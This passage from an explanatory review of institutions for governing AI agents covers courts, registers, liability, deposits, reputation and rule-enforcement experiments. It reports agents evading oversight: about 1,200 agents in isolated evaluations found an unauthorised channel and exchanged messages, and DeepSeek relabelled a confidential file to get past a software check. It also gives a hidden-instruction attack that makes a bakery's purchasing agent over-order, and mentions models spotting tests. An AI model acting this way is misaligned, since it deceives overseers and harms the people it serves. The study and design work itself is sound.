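| United States: five reviewers | 43.0 / 37.9 | 13.0 / 51.5 | 51.1 / 15.7 |
| Edo Japan: four parallel domains | 83.7 / 42.6 | 12.3 / 47.8 | 87.7 / 16.7 |
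| Athens: seven voters | 68.4 / 42.5 | 12.9 / 49.8 | 57.9 / 15.9 |

On the short tasks, each model did best with a different government, and the gap between the best and worst governments was 57 to 61 points, compared with 8 to 12 on the long tasks. The table supports Fei and colleagues' conclusion that no form is best everywhere. But the Qin-Han chain was the only government that beat the single agent in all six comparisons. A designer who cannot test every form might reasonably start with it, though some of its leads are small and each result comes from one run.

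Under the Tang procedure, review can stop tasks from finishing. With Kimi, the reviewer rejected up to 15 drafts in a row, and 18 of the 23 short tasks ran out of steps without its approval. The American version had five reviewers and no such loops, which is evidence against Fei and colleagues' suggestion that the share of stages devoted to review predicts this risk. Its reviewers ended a task when they rejected it, which prevented endless revision but also discarded work that an agent could have fixed. Limiting the number of revisions and then having someone else decide would avoid both problems.

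The governments also differed in their prompts and the amount of text they processed. With MiniMax, the Tang team processed about ten times as much text per short task as the single agent, so part of its advantage may come from the extra processing. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) recommends comparing the gain from an institution with the gain from a more capable model, and disabling the institution's supposed mechanism to see whether the gain disappears.

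All the agents in these teams worked for the same user, and none could gain by abusing its position. The experiment therefore compares ways of dividing work but does not show which form of government would best restrain a selfish agent.

### From complaint to appeal

Disputes can arise even under good laws, as when a buyer's agent pays for a translation and claims that pages are missing. In AgentCity, a case can begin when a person reviews the records, or when software detects that an agent's behavior has changed and freezes the job. Complaints from agents are another way to start a case, but they need a check on false reports, such as the one Ye and Steinhardt tested.

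The next step is to secure the evidence. An AgentCity agent must submit a cryptographic fingerprint of its work log before anyone evaluates the work. If the agent later edits the log, the fingerprint no longer matches. A matching fingerprint proves that the log has not changed, but not that it was true to begin with. The content of a record also matters. The mining tribunal that Marsden and colleagues built blamed fewer innocent agents once its warnings were more detailed. It left 28 cases unexplained both before and after the change, so it had become more accurate without becoming more cautious.

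AgentCity's judges are a panel of at least five people, who each put down a deposit and may not be linked to any participating agent. If there are seven judges and their deposits together equal the project's value, five who took bribes would risk deposits worth 71% of that value, so Ruan and Zhang conclude that bribery would not be profitable. But this assumes that corrupt judges expect to lose their deposits. If they see only a 10% chance of being caught, their combined expected loss is about 7% of the project's value.

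The agent's owner can lose a deposit or have the agent frozen. But the buyer still lacks the missing pages, so a useful court would also order a refund or completion of the work.

Ghoroghi gives an example of an appeal in the office building. At 13:20, the grid's agent asks the building to use 120 kW less power that afternoon and requires an answer within 60 seconds. The operator's agent offers to cut 150 kW, because it earns more for a larger cut. Software predicts that the hottest rooms would reach 27.5°C, with a margin of error of one degree. Since 28.5°C would exceed the entrenched limit of 28°C, the software blocks the plan and gives the reasons. The operator's agent then offers to cut 120 kW and cool the building in advance. The new upper estimate is 27.9°C, and the software accepts the plan 47 seconds after the grid's request.

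If the operator thought the refusal was wrong, it could appeal to human auditors, who would examine the software's past errors. They could hardly rule within 60 seconds, so a successful appeal would bring compensation rather than the lost contract. Ghoroghi invented this example, and notes that real margins of error are often larger. With a margin of 1.2 degrees, the software would have blocked the second plan too.

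Existing agent networks seem to have few institutions of this kind. Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, looked for 64 institutional functions in the network of agents around OpenClaw and found at most 19% of them. The checklist comes from a sociologist's theory of human societies and includes both a judiciary and "kinship and socialization", so the low score partly reflects functions that agents may not need.

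### Can a language model be the judge?

People cannot hear every dispute over a cheap translation, so an operator may want a language model to decide small cases. The experiments described earlier are a reason for caution. The model that looked for deception in Emergence World made some false accusations, and a note about duty made the voters in Rehm's ballots far more willing to accept their own removal. The wording of a party's statement might sway a judge in the same way. Giving the judge the contract and the delivery record before either side's arguments would reduce this risk.

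Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. If all three run on one model and make the same errors, the majority is still right only 90% of the time, and their unanimity makes the wrong verdicts look more certain. Ruan and Zhang raise this problem for agents that check one another's work, and recommend using models from several companies.

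A judge might also favour a party that runs on the same model as the judge, perhaps because that party's reasoning resembles its own. The NomicLaw votes cannot test this, because each group contained either copies of one model or one agent per model. A direct test would give a judge the same dispute twice, with each party's model writing the other party's statement the second time. If the judge favoured the same model both times, the operator would need a judge from a company whose models neither party uses.

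## Connecting AI agents to human rules

A marketplace for agents can run its own court, but its agents also deal with people and companies that never agreed to its rules. These outsiders rely on contract law, consumer law and customs such as answering complaints. Human rules can work on AI agents only if the agents recognise them and anyone harmed by a breach can find a person or company that will take responsibility for it. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that AI governance has concentrated on what the rules should be and neglected the institutions that produce and apply them.

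### How people coordinate punishment

Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and the political scientist Barry Weingast developed a theory of social order in which a *classification institution* publicly sorts conduct into punishable and not punishable. The institution may be a chief, a group of elders, a court or just a shared understanding. Ordinary members of the society then do most of the punishing, for example by criticising an offender or refusing to trade with them. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) applies this theory to language-model agents.

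The classification has to be public because uncoordinated punishment may not deter anyone. Suppose a seller gains $100 by passing off a used laptop as new, and loses $20 for each buyer that boycotts it. If ten buyers each apply their own standard and only four boycott the seller, it loses $80 and still gains $20 overall. If all ten follow the rulings of one tribunal, a ruling against the seller costs it $200, even if the tribunal has no police. Modern states also depend on such cooperation, because a court's ruling has little effect unless officials and businesses act on it.

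Each buyer that joins the boycott gives up a possible bargain, so it needs a reason to join. Hadfield and Weingast suggest that people punish partly to show that they still support the rules, which is also how silly rules can help a group.

AI agents could weaken this system without breaking any rule. If seven of the ten buyers hand their shopping to agents that consider only price and quality, at most three buyers will join the boycott. The seller then loses at most $60, so cheating is profitable again.

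### Values fixed in training

Agents need what Hadfield calls *normative competence*, which is the ability to notice sanctions, work out which conduct provoked them and adjust their behaviour. Sarkar and colleagues' definition also includes the ability and motivation to sanction others.

Training an agent to obey the law would not teach it what to do where laws and instructions leave gaps. Suppose a retailer tells its agent to choose suppliers by price, quality and reliability. People on social media accuse one supplier of not paying its taxes, and later a lower court rules against it. Whether the agent should keep buying from that supplier depends on how people in the trade treat accusations and rulings that may still be overturned. A developer could not settle this in advance for every trade and country.

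But one advantage of values fixed in training is that they do not change when the agents around it misbehave. In a market where sellers shun anyone who refuses to pay a bribe, an agent that only adjusted to sanctions would learn to pay. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) concludes that alignment during training cannot fully protect an agent from a manager's note, added while the agent is running, that allows it to break a rule. This supports Hadfield's claim that training does not settle how an agent behaves. It also shows the danger of agents that respond to their surroundings, because they may respond to someone with no right to change the rules.

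### Learning which chief to follow

Sarkar and colleagues built a *normative module*, which helps a language-model agent that is new to a group work out whose rulings the group follows. Vinitsky and colleagues' learning agents relied on a public record of sanctions, but a newcomer to a real group may see very few sanctions. If it can identify the group's authority, it can also learn the rules about conduct that it has never seen anyone punish.

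For each action the agent is considering, the module uses the language model to predict whether the community would criticise it and whether each institution would. The module then learns how much weight to give each institution using the Weighted Majority algorithm, which lowers an institution's weight when its verdict does not match the community's reaction.

Suppose a village has three chiefs, each with a weight of 1, and the module halves a chief's weight after each mismatch. One chief, Ophilia, says to pick apples, and the other two say to pick plums. The villagers follow Ophilia. The newcomer picks plums, because the two chiefs who favour them have a combined weight of 2 against Ophilia's 1, and its neighbours criticise it. Those two chiefs' weights fall to 0.5 each, so plums and apples are tied at 1. If the newcomer picks plums again, the two weights fall to 0.25 each, and apples win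 from then on by 1 to 0.5.

For yes-or-no questions, an agent that halves weights this way makes at most log *n* / log(4/3) mistakes when one of *n* institutions is always right. With 16 institutions, the limit is nine.

In the experiment, a newcomer running on GPT-4 joined a village where agents could harvest five crops. Its only guidance on arrival was to "be a good citizen". The other villagers were scripted programs that all picked the same crop and criticised anyone who did otherwise. The newcomer's behaviour settled after four to eight rounds.

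In the first test, the village had one chief, whom the villagers ignored. A newcomer with the module almost never followed the chief when there were five villagers, but sometimes did when there was one. A newcomer without the module often kept obeying the chief despite the criticism. In the second test, the village had several chiefs, and the villagers followed one of them. The newcomer with the module picked the right crop at least 90% of the time in every version, while the one without it often failed to settle on that crop.

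Sarkar and colleagues ran each version only three times, and their villagers never disagreed with one another. The researchers told agents that the community did better when everyone harvested the same crop, but did not build that benefit into the simulation, so the newcomer had nothing to gain by ignoring criticism. The module also prompted the model to reason about criticism and authority. A newer model might do as well with just a sentence telling it to find out whom the villagers obey.

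A bigger problem for human law is that the module learns which authority a group follows, even when the group should follow a different one. If every agent in a marketplace ignored the consumer court, a newcomer would learn to ignore it too. A designer could build some authorities in from the start, such as the courts of the principal's country, and let the agent learn only about the others.

### Identities and certificates

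An AI agent that understands the law may still break it, and the victim then needs someone to sue. Hadfield points out that a lawsuit ordinarily needs a defendant with a registered name and an address where the claimant can deliver legal papers. Companies provide both when they register, so a customer can sue one without tracking down its shareholders. Hadfield proposes a similar public register for AI agents.

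*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes the technical systems that connecting agents to human rules would need. *Identity binding* first confirms who a person or company is, then links that identity to an agent or its actions. The identity does not have to be public. An intermediary could hold it and release it only for a legal claim, much as internet providers can share information about a user in a criminal investigation.

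An *agent ID* identifies one running copy of an agent. This is more useful than naming the model, because two copies of the same model may have different users, tools and memories. The ID can also link an agent to any sub-agents it creates. Without this link, an owner could have an agent divide a harmful task among sub-agents that seem unrelated.

*Certification* gives other parties information about an agent, such as which tools it can use or whether it deletes confidential information. Reid and colleagues use the term *attestation* for a claim that another party can verify without trusting whoever issued it. But some properties are hard to verify, and a careless certifier may be worse than none. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that websites with its certificate were significantly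 less trustworthy than those without. This can happen when untrustworthy sites gain the most from a certificate that is easy to get.

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose *regulatory markets* to address governments' weak technical knowledge and the public's weak control over industry. A government would set a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to work out how companies can meet it. Companies would choose among these regulators, which would have to keep showing the government that their methods achieved the outcome. But companies may prefer the most lenient regulator, so the government would still need enough expertise to tell a lenient regulator from an efficient one.

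### Reporting harm and undoing it

A developer may not see what happens after its agent sends a harmful message to someone else's agent, and nobody may be monitoring an agent that runs on its owner's computer. Chan and colleagues therefore want *incident reporting* systems to accept reports from agents as well as people. Ye and Steinhardt's experiments suggest that such systems could receive a flood of false reports. Tying each report to a verified identity could reduce their number. Confidential reporting, which the aviation industry uses, might encourage companies to report their own failures.

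*Rollbacks* cancel or reverse an agent's actions, much as a bank can void a fraudulent payment. They work well for some digital transactions but cannot undo a physical injury. They can also give users less reason to supervise their agents, if users expect a free refund when something goes wrong. Chan and colleagues suggest making rollbacks part of an insurance policy in which the user pays a premium or a share of each loss.

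### From a bad purchase to the person who pays

Suppose a bakery tells its agent to buy 20 phone chargers at $20 each. The seller's page contains a hidden instruction for visiting agents to order 200, and the bakery's agent passes this instruction to a sub-agent.

1. The marketplace checks the sub-agent's ID, which links it to the bakery. The registration is valid and the total of $4,000 is below the bakery's spending limit, so the sale goes through.
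2. The bakery notices the payment the next morning and files an incident report with the order number and the agent's ID.
3. An investigator reads the log, which includes the hidden text as the agent received it.
4. The marketplace cancels the 150 chargers that the seller has not yet shipped and refunds $3,000.
5. The bakery keeps the 20 chargers it wanted but also has 30 it did not want, which cost $600. It gives the investigator's findings to the intermediary that holds the seller's legal identity and asks for a name and address.

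Who should pay the remaining $600 depends on what went wrong:

| What the investigator finds | Who should probably pay |
|---|---|
| The seller planted the hidden text | The seller |
| The bakery's owner typed 200 by mistake | The bakery |
| The agent misread a clear order without any interference | The bakery at first, perhaps with a claim against the developer |
| The agent had a false certificate of resistance to hidden instructions | The seller if it planted the text, and perhaps the certifier if the seller cannot pay |

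A $600 claim may not justify a lawyer's fee. The bakery is more likely to get its money if the marketplace holds a deposit from the seller and can deduct the loss from it. Without a deposit or insurance, the bakery might identify the seller, win in court and still get nothing if the seller is a company with no assets.

### Liability for the principal

The simplest rule would be *strict liability*, which makes principals pay for harm their agents cause even when the principals were not careless. Suppose a firm can spend $1,000 on checks that reduce the chance of its agent causing a $50,000 loss to others from 5% to 1%. The checks prevent $2,000 of harm on average, so they are worth doing, but a firm that cared only about its own money would pay for them only if it were liable for the loss. Strict liability also means victims don't have to prove what a principal could have foreseen.

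The main objection is that a principal may have little control over what it has to pay for. *Positive Alignment* (2026) notes that strict liability would hold developers or owners accountable for conduct that is often unpredictable. A bakery cannot inspect the model behind its purchasing agent, but the developer can at least test it, and would have a reason to if it had to share the cost. Hadfield adds that tracing every transaction back to an individual is expensive, which is one reason the law came to treat companies as legal persons.

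### Agents that follow the law

Chan and colleagues mention a proposal by O'Keefe and others to train agents to follow the law. Such an agent could refuse to commit an offence, whereas liability works only through the principal's fear of paying damages afterwards. This matters most when the harm is irreversible, or when the principal has no money and is willing to break the law. An agent that refused to help with a fraud would protect victims who could never recover their losses in court.

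An agent cannot simply obey the law when the law is unclear or when two countries require opposite things. If it refused every doubtful request, it would be nearly useless, but if it resolved doubts in its principal's favour, it would act like an overeager lawyer. The manager's note also suggests that an agent trained to obey the law may still break it when given a convincing excuse. Even an agent that reliably obeys the law will have accidents, so training agents to be lawful does not settle who pays for them.

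### Limited legal personhood

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving some agents particular legal rights and duties without treating them as people. It describes personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can grant separately, much as Ostrom described property rights. An agent could, for example, make contracts and face penalties without having a vote, and nobody would first have to decide whether it is conscious.

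The strongest example from Leibo and colleagues is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, the victim has no owner to sue. Leibo and colleagues compare the agent to a ship whose owner hides behind foreign companies. Under maritime law, a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay a claim if nobody comes forward to defend it. Similarly, a court could seize an agent's money or order that its software be shut down.

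Ships are easier to arrest than AI agents, though. A ship in harbour is valuable and is in one place, while an agent can run on a server abroad, with copies elsewhere and its money in a wallet that the court cannot open. The court would probably need help from the companies that host the agent or process its payments.

A more general objection is that personhood could protect the people who profit from an agent. Suppose an owner gives an agent $10,000, takes out its profits every week and lets it cause $50,000 of damage. If only the agent is liable, its victims lose at least $40,000 while the owner keeps the profits. Insurance, which Hadfield mentions as an alternative to assets, could cover the victims' remaining losses. The law could also keep the owner liable whenever an agent has one, and make the agent liable only for what the owner cannot pay.

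Leibo and colleagues doubt that requiring every agent to have a human or corporate sponsor would be enough, because sponsors die or hide. Hadfield's proposal partly addresses this problem. If businesses had to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, a government could cut off the agent's income by ending its registration when the sponsor disappeared. The agent could still trade with businesses that ignored this duty, so a court might need a way to act against the agent itself. The case for personhood is therefore strongest as a backup for agents without a sponsor, and much weaker for an ordinary shopping agent whose principal is easy to find.

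### The dangers of a register

All of these approaches work better when victims can identify an agent, but identification creates risks. Chan and colleagues warn that a leak of identity records could expose users, and that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers and people with unpopular ideas. Attackers could also use agent IDs to find valuable targets and send them malicious instructions. Agents that sign contracts usually need a link to a legal identity, which is hardly necessary for an agent that only looks up the weather.

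A register also gives power to whoever runs it. Hadfield wants governments to be able to use registration as an off-switch, since an agent would quickly lose its economic value if its registration were revoked. Revocation could stop a dangerous agent within hours. But a government could also use it against a political opponent's agents, and a mistaken decision about one widely used model could disable thousands of businesses at once.

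*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that companies that build agents should not own or operate the legal infrastructure that governs them, which would include the register, because of conflicts of interest and the need for oversight. Hadfield adds that a private register can manage relations only among its own members and the parties to a transaction, so a bystander harmed by an agent would still need a public one.

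A government could divide these powers. One body could hold the identities, another could investigate agents, and a court could decide whether to suspend them. Emergency suspensions could expire after a few days unless the court extended them. Dividing the powers would make abuse harder but would also slow the response to a fast-moving attack.

### Official standards in late 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started work on technical standards for AI agents, led by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation and announced on 17 February (Werner, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Promote Secure, Interoperable Autonomous Systems*). According to the official page for NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, its aims include supporting industry-led standards and open protocols so that agents can act securely for users and work across different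 systems. Such standards could help one marketplace read an ID issued by another, but they would not determine who pays for a bad purchase.

On 22 January 2026, Singapore launched guidance for organisations that use agents. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes technical and non-technical measures to reduce risks. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The government released version 1.5 in May, drawing on feedback from more than 60 companies and expanding the guidance on multi-agent risks and human accountability, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026).

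In early 2026, Hadfield wrote that the United States had no registration system specifically for AI, although ordinary business registration applied to AI companies, and products such as medical devices had their own registers. China, she wrote, already required registration for algorithms and chatbots. Chan and colleagues suggest that agent IDs could build on legal duties to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The bakery would learn from such a notice alone that it was dealing with a seller's AI agent, but not whom to ask for the $600.

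## Do human institutional designs transfer to AI agents?

Fines, courts and elections work among people partly because of facts that nobody had to design: a person has one body, cannot easily change her identity and usually has something to lose. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* points out that human institutions often rely on lasting identities, reputations and reciprocity, while an owner can copy, replace or reconfigure an AI agent. It therefore treats theories about people as a starting point and says experiments are needed to show which designs still work.

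### The assumption behind each device

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, take the question one device at a time. They start from the tools that governments use against cartels, such as fines, audits and rewards for informers, and look for a counterpart to each among AI agents. The same approach works for other institutions:

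| Human device | What it assumes about people | What differs for AI agents | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines | The offender has money and wants to keep it | An agent may own nothing, and a loss may not affect its choices | Take a deposit from the principal |
| Reputation | People keep one name for years | An owner can rename an agent or replace its model | Attach the record to the principal and log changes of model |
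| Exclusion | Coming back under a new name is hard | A new name may cost nothing | Charge for names, or allow one per principal |
| Voting | Each voter is one person with her own judgement | Copies add votes and share mistakes | Give votes to principals |
| Leniency for informers | Conspirators know what they did and fear that another will confess first | Agents may collude without recognising it, and copies may all stay silent | Reward evidence that software can check |
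| Courts | Cases arrive slowly enough for people to hear them | An agent can repeat a breach thousands of times before a hearing | Freeze the agent automatically, then allow an appeal to a person |

Idowu and colleagues suggest penalties that don't involve money, such as lowering an agent's reward during training, taking away some of its tools or limiting which agents it can deal with. They describe an experiment by Chica and others in which pricing agents lost reward for charging more than the market average. Collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. The researchers could write that penalty into the agents' learning rule, but a marketplace cannot do this to an agent that belongs to another company.

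Reputation can fail in two ways. Idowu and colleagues imagine a developer whose "Model A" has a bad record. The developer changes 1% of its parameters and releases it as "Model A.1" to start with a clean record. An owner can also put a new model behind a name with an excellent record, so that the new model is trusted because of its predecessor's record.

### Why exclusion fails when a new name is free

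Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied people who could easily change their names online. In their model, players meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other loses 1. After each round, a share *α* of the players leaves for good, and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the history attached to each name.

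Suppose first that names are permanent, and that players cooperate with everyone except those who broke this rule in the previous round. A player that cheats gains 1 point immediately. To return to good standing, it must cooperate in the next round while its partner cheats, so it gets −1 instead of 1. It loses those 2 points only if it is still in the game, which has probability 1 − *α*, so cheating brings no net gain if 2(1 − *α*) is at least 1, that is, if *α* is at most one half.

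If players can change names freely, the cheat takes a new name before each round, and its partners treat it as an innocent newcomer. It then gets 2 in every round instead of 1. When *α* is 0.1, a player stays for ten rounds on average, so the cheat earns 20 and an honest player earns 10.

Cooperation could still survive if everyone agreed to cheat forever once anyone cheated, because a cheater would then ruin the market it hoped to return to. But this is permanent retaliation again, so one malicious player or one honest mistake would also ruin the market.

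A sturdier arrangement makes newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment until they have built up a record. A cheat that changed its name would have to start over. Honest newcomers are treated badly too, because they can't be told apart from cheats using new names. But Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium sustains substantially more cooperation than this one.

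This loss could be greater among AI agents, because many exist for only one task. A shopping agent that makes a single purchase is a newcomer in its only trade. Its *α* is also close to 1, so even a permanent name would not deter it from cheating. The shopper who sent it will probably return, so it makes more sense to attach the record to her.

Friedman and Resnick suggest giving each person a single identifier in each community, one that nobody can replace or trace to a real name. Giving each AI agent one identifier would achieve nothing, since its principal can always make another agent. Each principal would need to have a single identifier instead, which requires some form of identity binding.

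### A deposit that restores deterrence

A marketplace can also require a deposit for each new name. It returns the deposit when an agent leaves in good standing and keeps it when its court finds that the agent cheated. Suppose each point in the game is worth $10, so an honest trade earns $10 and cheating an honest partner earns $20. If the court catches 80% of cheats, a cheat who put down a deposit of *D* loses 0.8*D* on average. Cheating stops paying once this loss exceeds the extra $10, so the deposit must be above $12.50.

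| Deposit | Average earnings per trade from cheating | Earnings per trade from honesty |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20 | $10 |
| $10 | $12 | $10 |
| $15 | $8 | $10 |

Taking a new name does not undo this penalty, because the new name needs another deposit. The scheme also works if the court makes some mistakes. If the court wrongly takes the $15 from 5% of honest traders, honesty still earns $9.25 on average, which is more than $8. The scheme can even work on an agent that ignores the deposit, because the owner loses the money and so has a reason to fix or replace the agent.

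The calculation assumes one trade at a time, which is reasonable for a person but not for software. An agent could open ten trades under one name, cheat in all of them and gain an extra $100 before the first ruling, while risking only one $15 deposit. The marketplace would need to require a deposit for each open trade or limit how many trades a new name can have open.

Friedman and Resnick object that entry fees keep out people who would gain little from joining. A refundable deposit is milder, but a user making a single $5 purchase may still not want to tie up $15. Scaling the deposit to the value of the trade would help her, as long as the gain from cheating is also smaller in small trades.

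### Independence and speed

Cartel investigators often start from suspiciously similar prices, because independent firms seldom change prices together by accident. Idowu and colleagues warn that AI agents with the same training may change prices together without coordinating. Five sellers running copies of one model could all raise a price by the same amount on the same morning because they read the same news. A court that treated this as proof of conspiracy would punish innocent firms, though customers would pay the higher price whether or not the firms had conspired.

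Leniency for informers could also work less well among copies of one model. In the European truck cartel, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the arrangement. Such programmes work because each member fears that another will confess first. Two copies with the same evidence might reason alike and both stay silent, so neither would have much to fear. Nobody seems to have tested this. Idowu and colleagues argue separately that an agent may have learned to collude by trial and error without any internal state that amounts to knowing about it, so it would have nothing to confess.

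Banerjee proposes a way for a platform to break up price collusion without needing a confession. The platform promises to make up the lost revenue of the first agent to cut its price, but only if the others cut theirs to punish it. Each agent can then undercut the cartel safely, and in theory the collusion collapses without the platform ever paying. The scheme needs careful limits, because agents might take turns colluding and defecting to collect the payments.

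Agents' speed causes problems for any institution that relies on the effort a task takes to limit how often it is done. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* gives the example of scientific journals. Writing a paper used to take a researcher months, which limited how many papers reviewers had to read, but an agent can produce papers much faster. Under the proposed fix, operators earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them to submit papers. An operator would still have to check the reviews, since agents could earn credits with superficial ones. Complaints and lawsuits could need a similar system.

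### What may work better among agents

The operator of an AI agent platform can record every message, payment and change to an agent's memory, and can use software to search those records continuously, whereas a cartel investigator has to rely on finding a memo or getting a confession. Idowu and colleagues also suggest replaying an episode without the agents' communication to see whether the suspicious coordination persists, which no court can do with people.

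An operator can record only the channels it knows about, and agents may hide messages in innocent-looking text. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations were supposed to work in isolation. According to *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, they found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Rules enforced by software can hold even when agents try to break them. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026), agents agreed on fishing limits, which software then enforced. Agents told to maximise their own payoff tried to exceed the limit in 28.2% of rounds, but the software cut their catch back to it. However, the agents often set limits far below what the lake could sustain, and when a limit was provably inefficient, they renegotiated it in only 12.2% of rounds.

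The most distinctive advantage of working with AI agents is that designers can test an institution before anyone depends on it. They can run the same agents under two sets of rules without the agents remembering the first set, as people would. Such tests are also cheap, and Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, ran 5,280 simulated episodes for about $3 in model fees. Their main weakness is that some models can detect a test and behave differently, as Pierucci and colleagues note.

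### Changing one rule at a time

*Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) keeps the agents and their task the same and changes only the sentence that states who bears a loss. Three agents play a game in which they start with 12 units between them and have three rounds to pay a required sum into a common fund. When they fall short, a rule determines which agent is eliminated. If they are still short after the last round, all remaining agents are eliminated. Elimination stands in for consequences such as shutting an agent down or limiting its access.

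Chen combined 19 ways of dividing the 12 units with 12 possible sums to make 228 situations. Seven models played through all of them under five rules, for a total of 33,924 games. The table shows the average percentage of agents eliminated.

| Model | Nobody until the end | One at random | One by vote | The poorest | The richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41 | 16 | 18 | 48 | 9 |
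| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 40 | 76 | 71 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 15 | 32 | 34 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0 | 9 | 8 | 15 | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 18 | 35 | 19 | 42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 21 | 47 | 46 | 58 |

Changing the rule for a given model moved the figure by 22 to 58 percentage points. Changing the model under a given rule moved it by 31 to 68 points, so the model mattered at least as much as the rule. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the most dangerous for four other models. Waiting until the end was the safest rule for six of the seven models, so a designer might reasonably test it first, although Chen's conclusion that there is no safe default is strictly true.

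Eliminating the poorest agent was not clearly the safest rule for any model in any situation. Suppose three agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and must together contribute 10. The two richer agents could contribute the full amount in the first round. But if everyone withholds in that round, the game eliminates the agent with 1 unit, and the other two can still contribute the full amount later. An agent that gives generously at the start also risks becoming the poorest.

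Chen then removed the words that named the poorest agent as the victim, leaving the consequence unchanged. In one-round games with GPT-5.1, the share of games that eliminated a poorest agent fell from 81% to 22%. In three-round games it fell only from 87% to 65%, because agents could infer the rule from the first elimination. Chen takes this as evidence that the targeting comes from naming a victim rather than from the payoffs. But removing the words also changed what the agents knew about the payoffs. An agent that does not know who will bear the loss cannot know that it is safe, so it has a better reason to contribute. The agents may therefore have calculated sensibly in both cases.

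The standard prompt also told agents to survive and become the richest, which does little to encourage generosity. When Chen gave them a cooperative goal instead, the share of three-round games in which a poorest agent was eliminated fell from 87% to 68%, about as much as it fell when Chen hid the victim. The game is also very simple: agents cannot communicate, and elimination is the only loss they can suffer. Chen therefore recommends repeating the tests for each deployment and whenever the model, the prompt or the rule changes, instead of relying on these figures.

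### What the guard checks

Abdullah X varied both what an agent knew about a rule and how software enforced it. An agent at one organisation, Alpha, had a confidential file and a task that needed a specialist. It could use a colleague at Alpha or, for a greater reward, a specialist at another organisation, Beta. Sending the file to Beta required either approval or an authorised removal of the sensitive parts. Four models went through the same 96 scenarios, giving 384 episodes for each arrangement.

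| Arrangement | Episodes with a violation | Episodes completed without one |
|---|---|---|
| No rule given | 46 | 332 |
| Short written rule | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed rule plus the file's original permission | 7 | 359 |
| Software that checks the file's current label | 22 | 358 |
| Software that checks the original permission | 0 | 367 |

All 22 violations under the label check came from scenarios where an ordinary edit could change the label. In one, DeepSeek V3.2 relabelled the file, and the software then let it send the file to Beta. The prompt had not told it to look for a loophole. DeepSeek committed 18 of the 22 violations, and two of the four models committed none. Abdullah X built this flaw on purpose, so the result shows that some models will use such a flaw, but not how common such flaws are in real systems.

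No violations occurred under either the detailed rule or the software check on the original permission. Agents with the detailed rule never tried to break it. Agents under the software check attempted violations in 51 episodes, but the software blocked them each time and let them choose another action. They then finished the task properly in 44 of the 51. A designer who cannot count on the next model being as obedient would prefer the software check, but could use both. Zero violations in 384 episodes is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

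The detailed rule did much better than the written ban in the Cournot experiment, perhaps because it was clearer. It stated that relabelling or summarising a file does not lift its restriction, and it pointed agents to permitted alternatives.

### Institutions first or dispositions first

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* claims only that safety is partly a matter of institutions. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* goes further and argues that researchers must evaluate societies of agents as governed systems. It calls for research into what makes a sanction understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible, rather than for more punishment. It also argues that researchers should vary the group and the means of enforcement as well as the model.

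Huang and colleagues argue that institutions cannot be enough, because no contract can cover everything. Suppose two firms' agents build software together. A contract can require each agent to contribute code, but if nobody can verify effort, each agent does better by contributing careless work. The researchers prove that self-interested agents fall short of the best result under any mechanism available to the designer. The proof assumes that, whatever the mechanism, in some situations the best outcome is not stable for such agents. The shortfall follows almost directly from this assumption, so the argument's strength depends on how often it holds. Huang and colleagues accept that the assumption fails when a contract can specify everything relevant, but they consider such contracts unrealistic.

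Their solution is a *prosocial* agent, which values its own payoff plus *λ* times the group's total payoff. In the public goods game with four agents, contributing 10 units leaves an agent 6 worse off but raises the group's total by 6, so a prosocial agent contributes if *λ* is above 1. Huang and colleagues estimated *λ* from how five models played simple games without any instruction about motives. Their estimate for GPT-4o was 4.1 or more. For the other four models, including GPT-5.4, they could not distinguish *λ* from zero.

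The next experiment combined different motives with different contracts in a prisoner's dilemma where the contract could not cover effort. The table gives the five models' average efficiency score as a percentage.

| Instruction to agents | No contract | Written contract, not enforced | Contract enforced by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 0.0 | 10.4 | 38.9 |
| No instruction about motives | 9.2 | 88.7 | 87.3 |
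| Maximise the group's payoff | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

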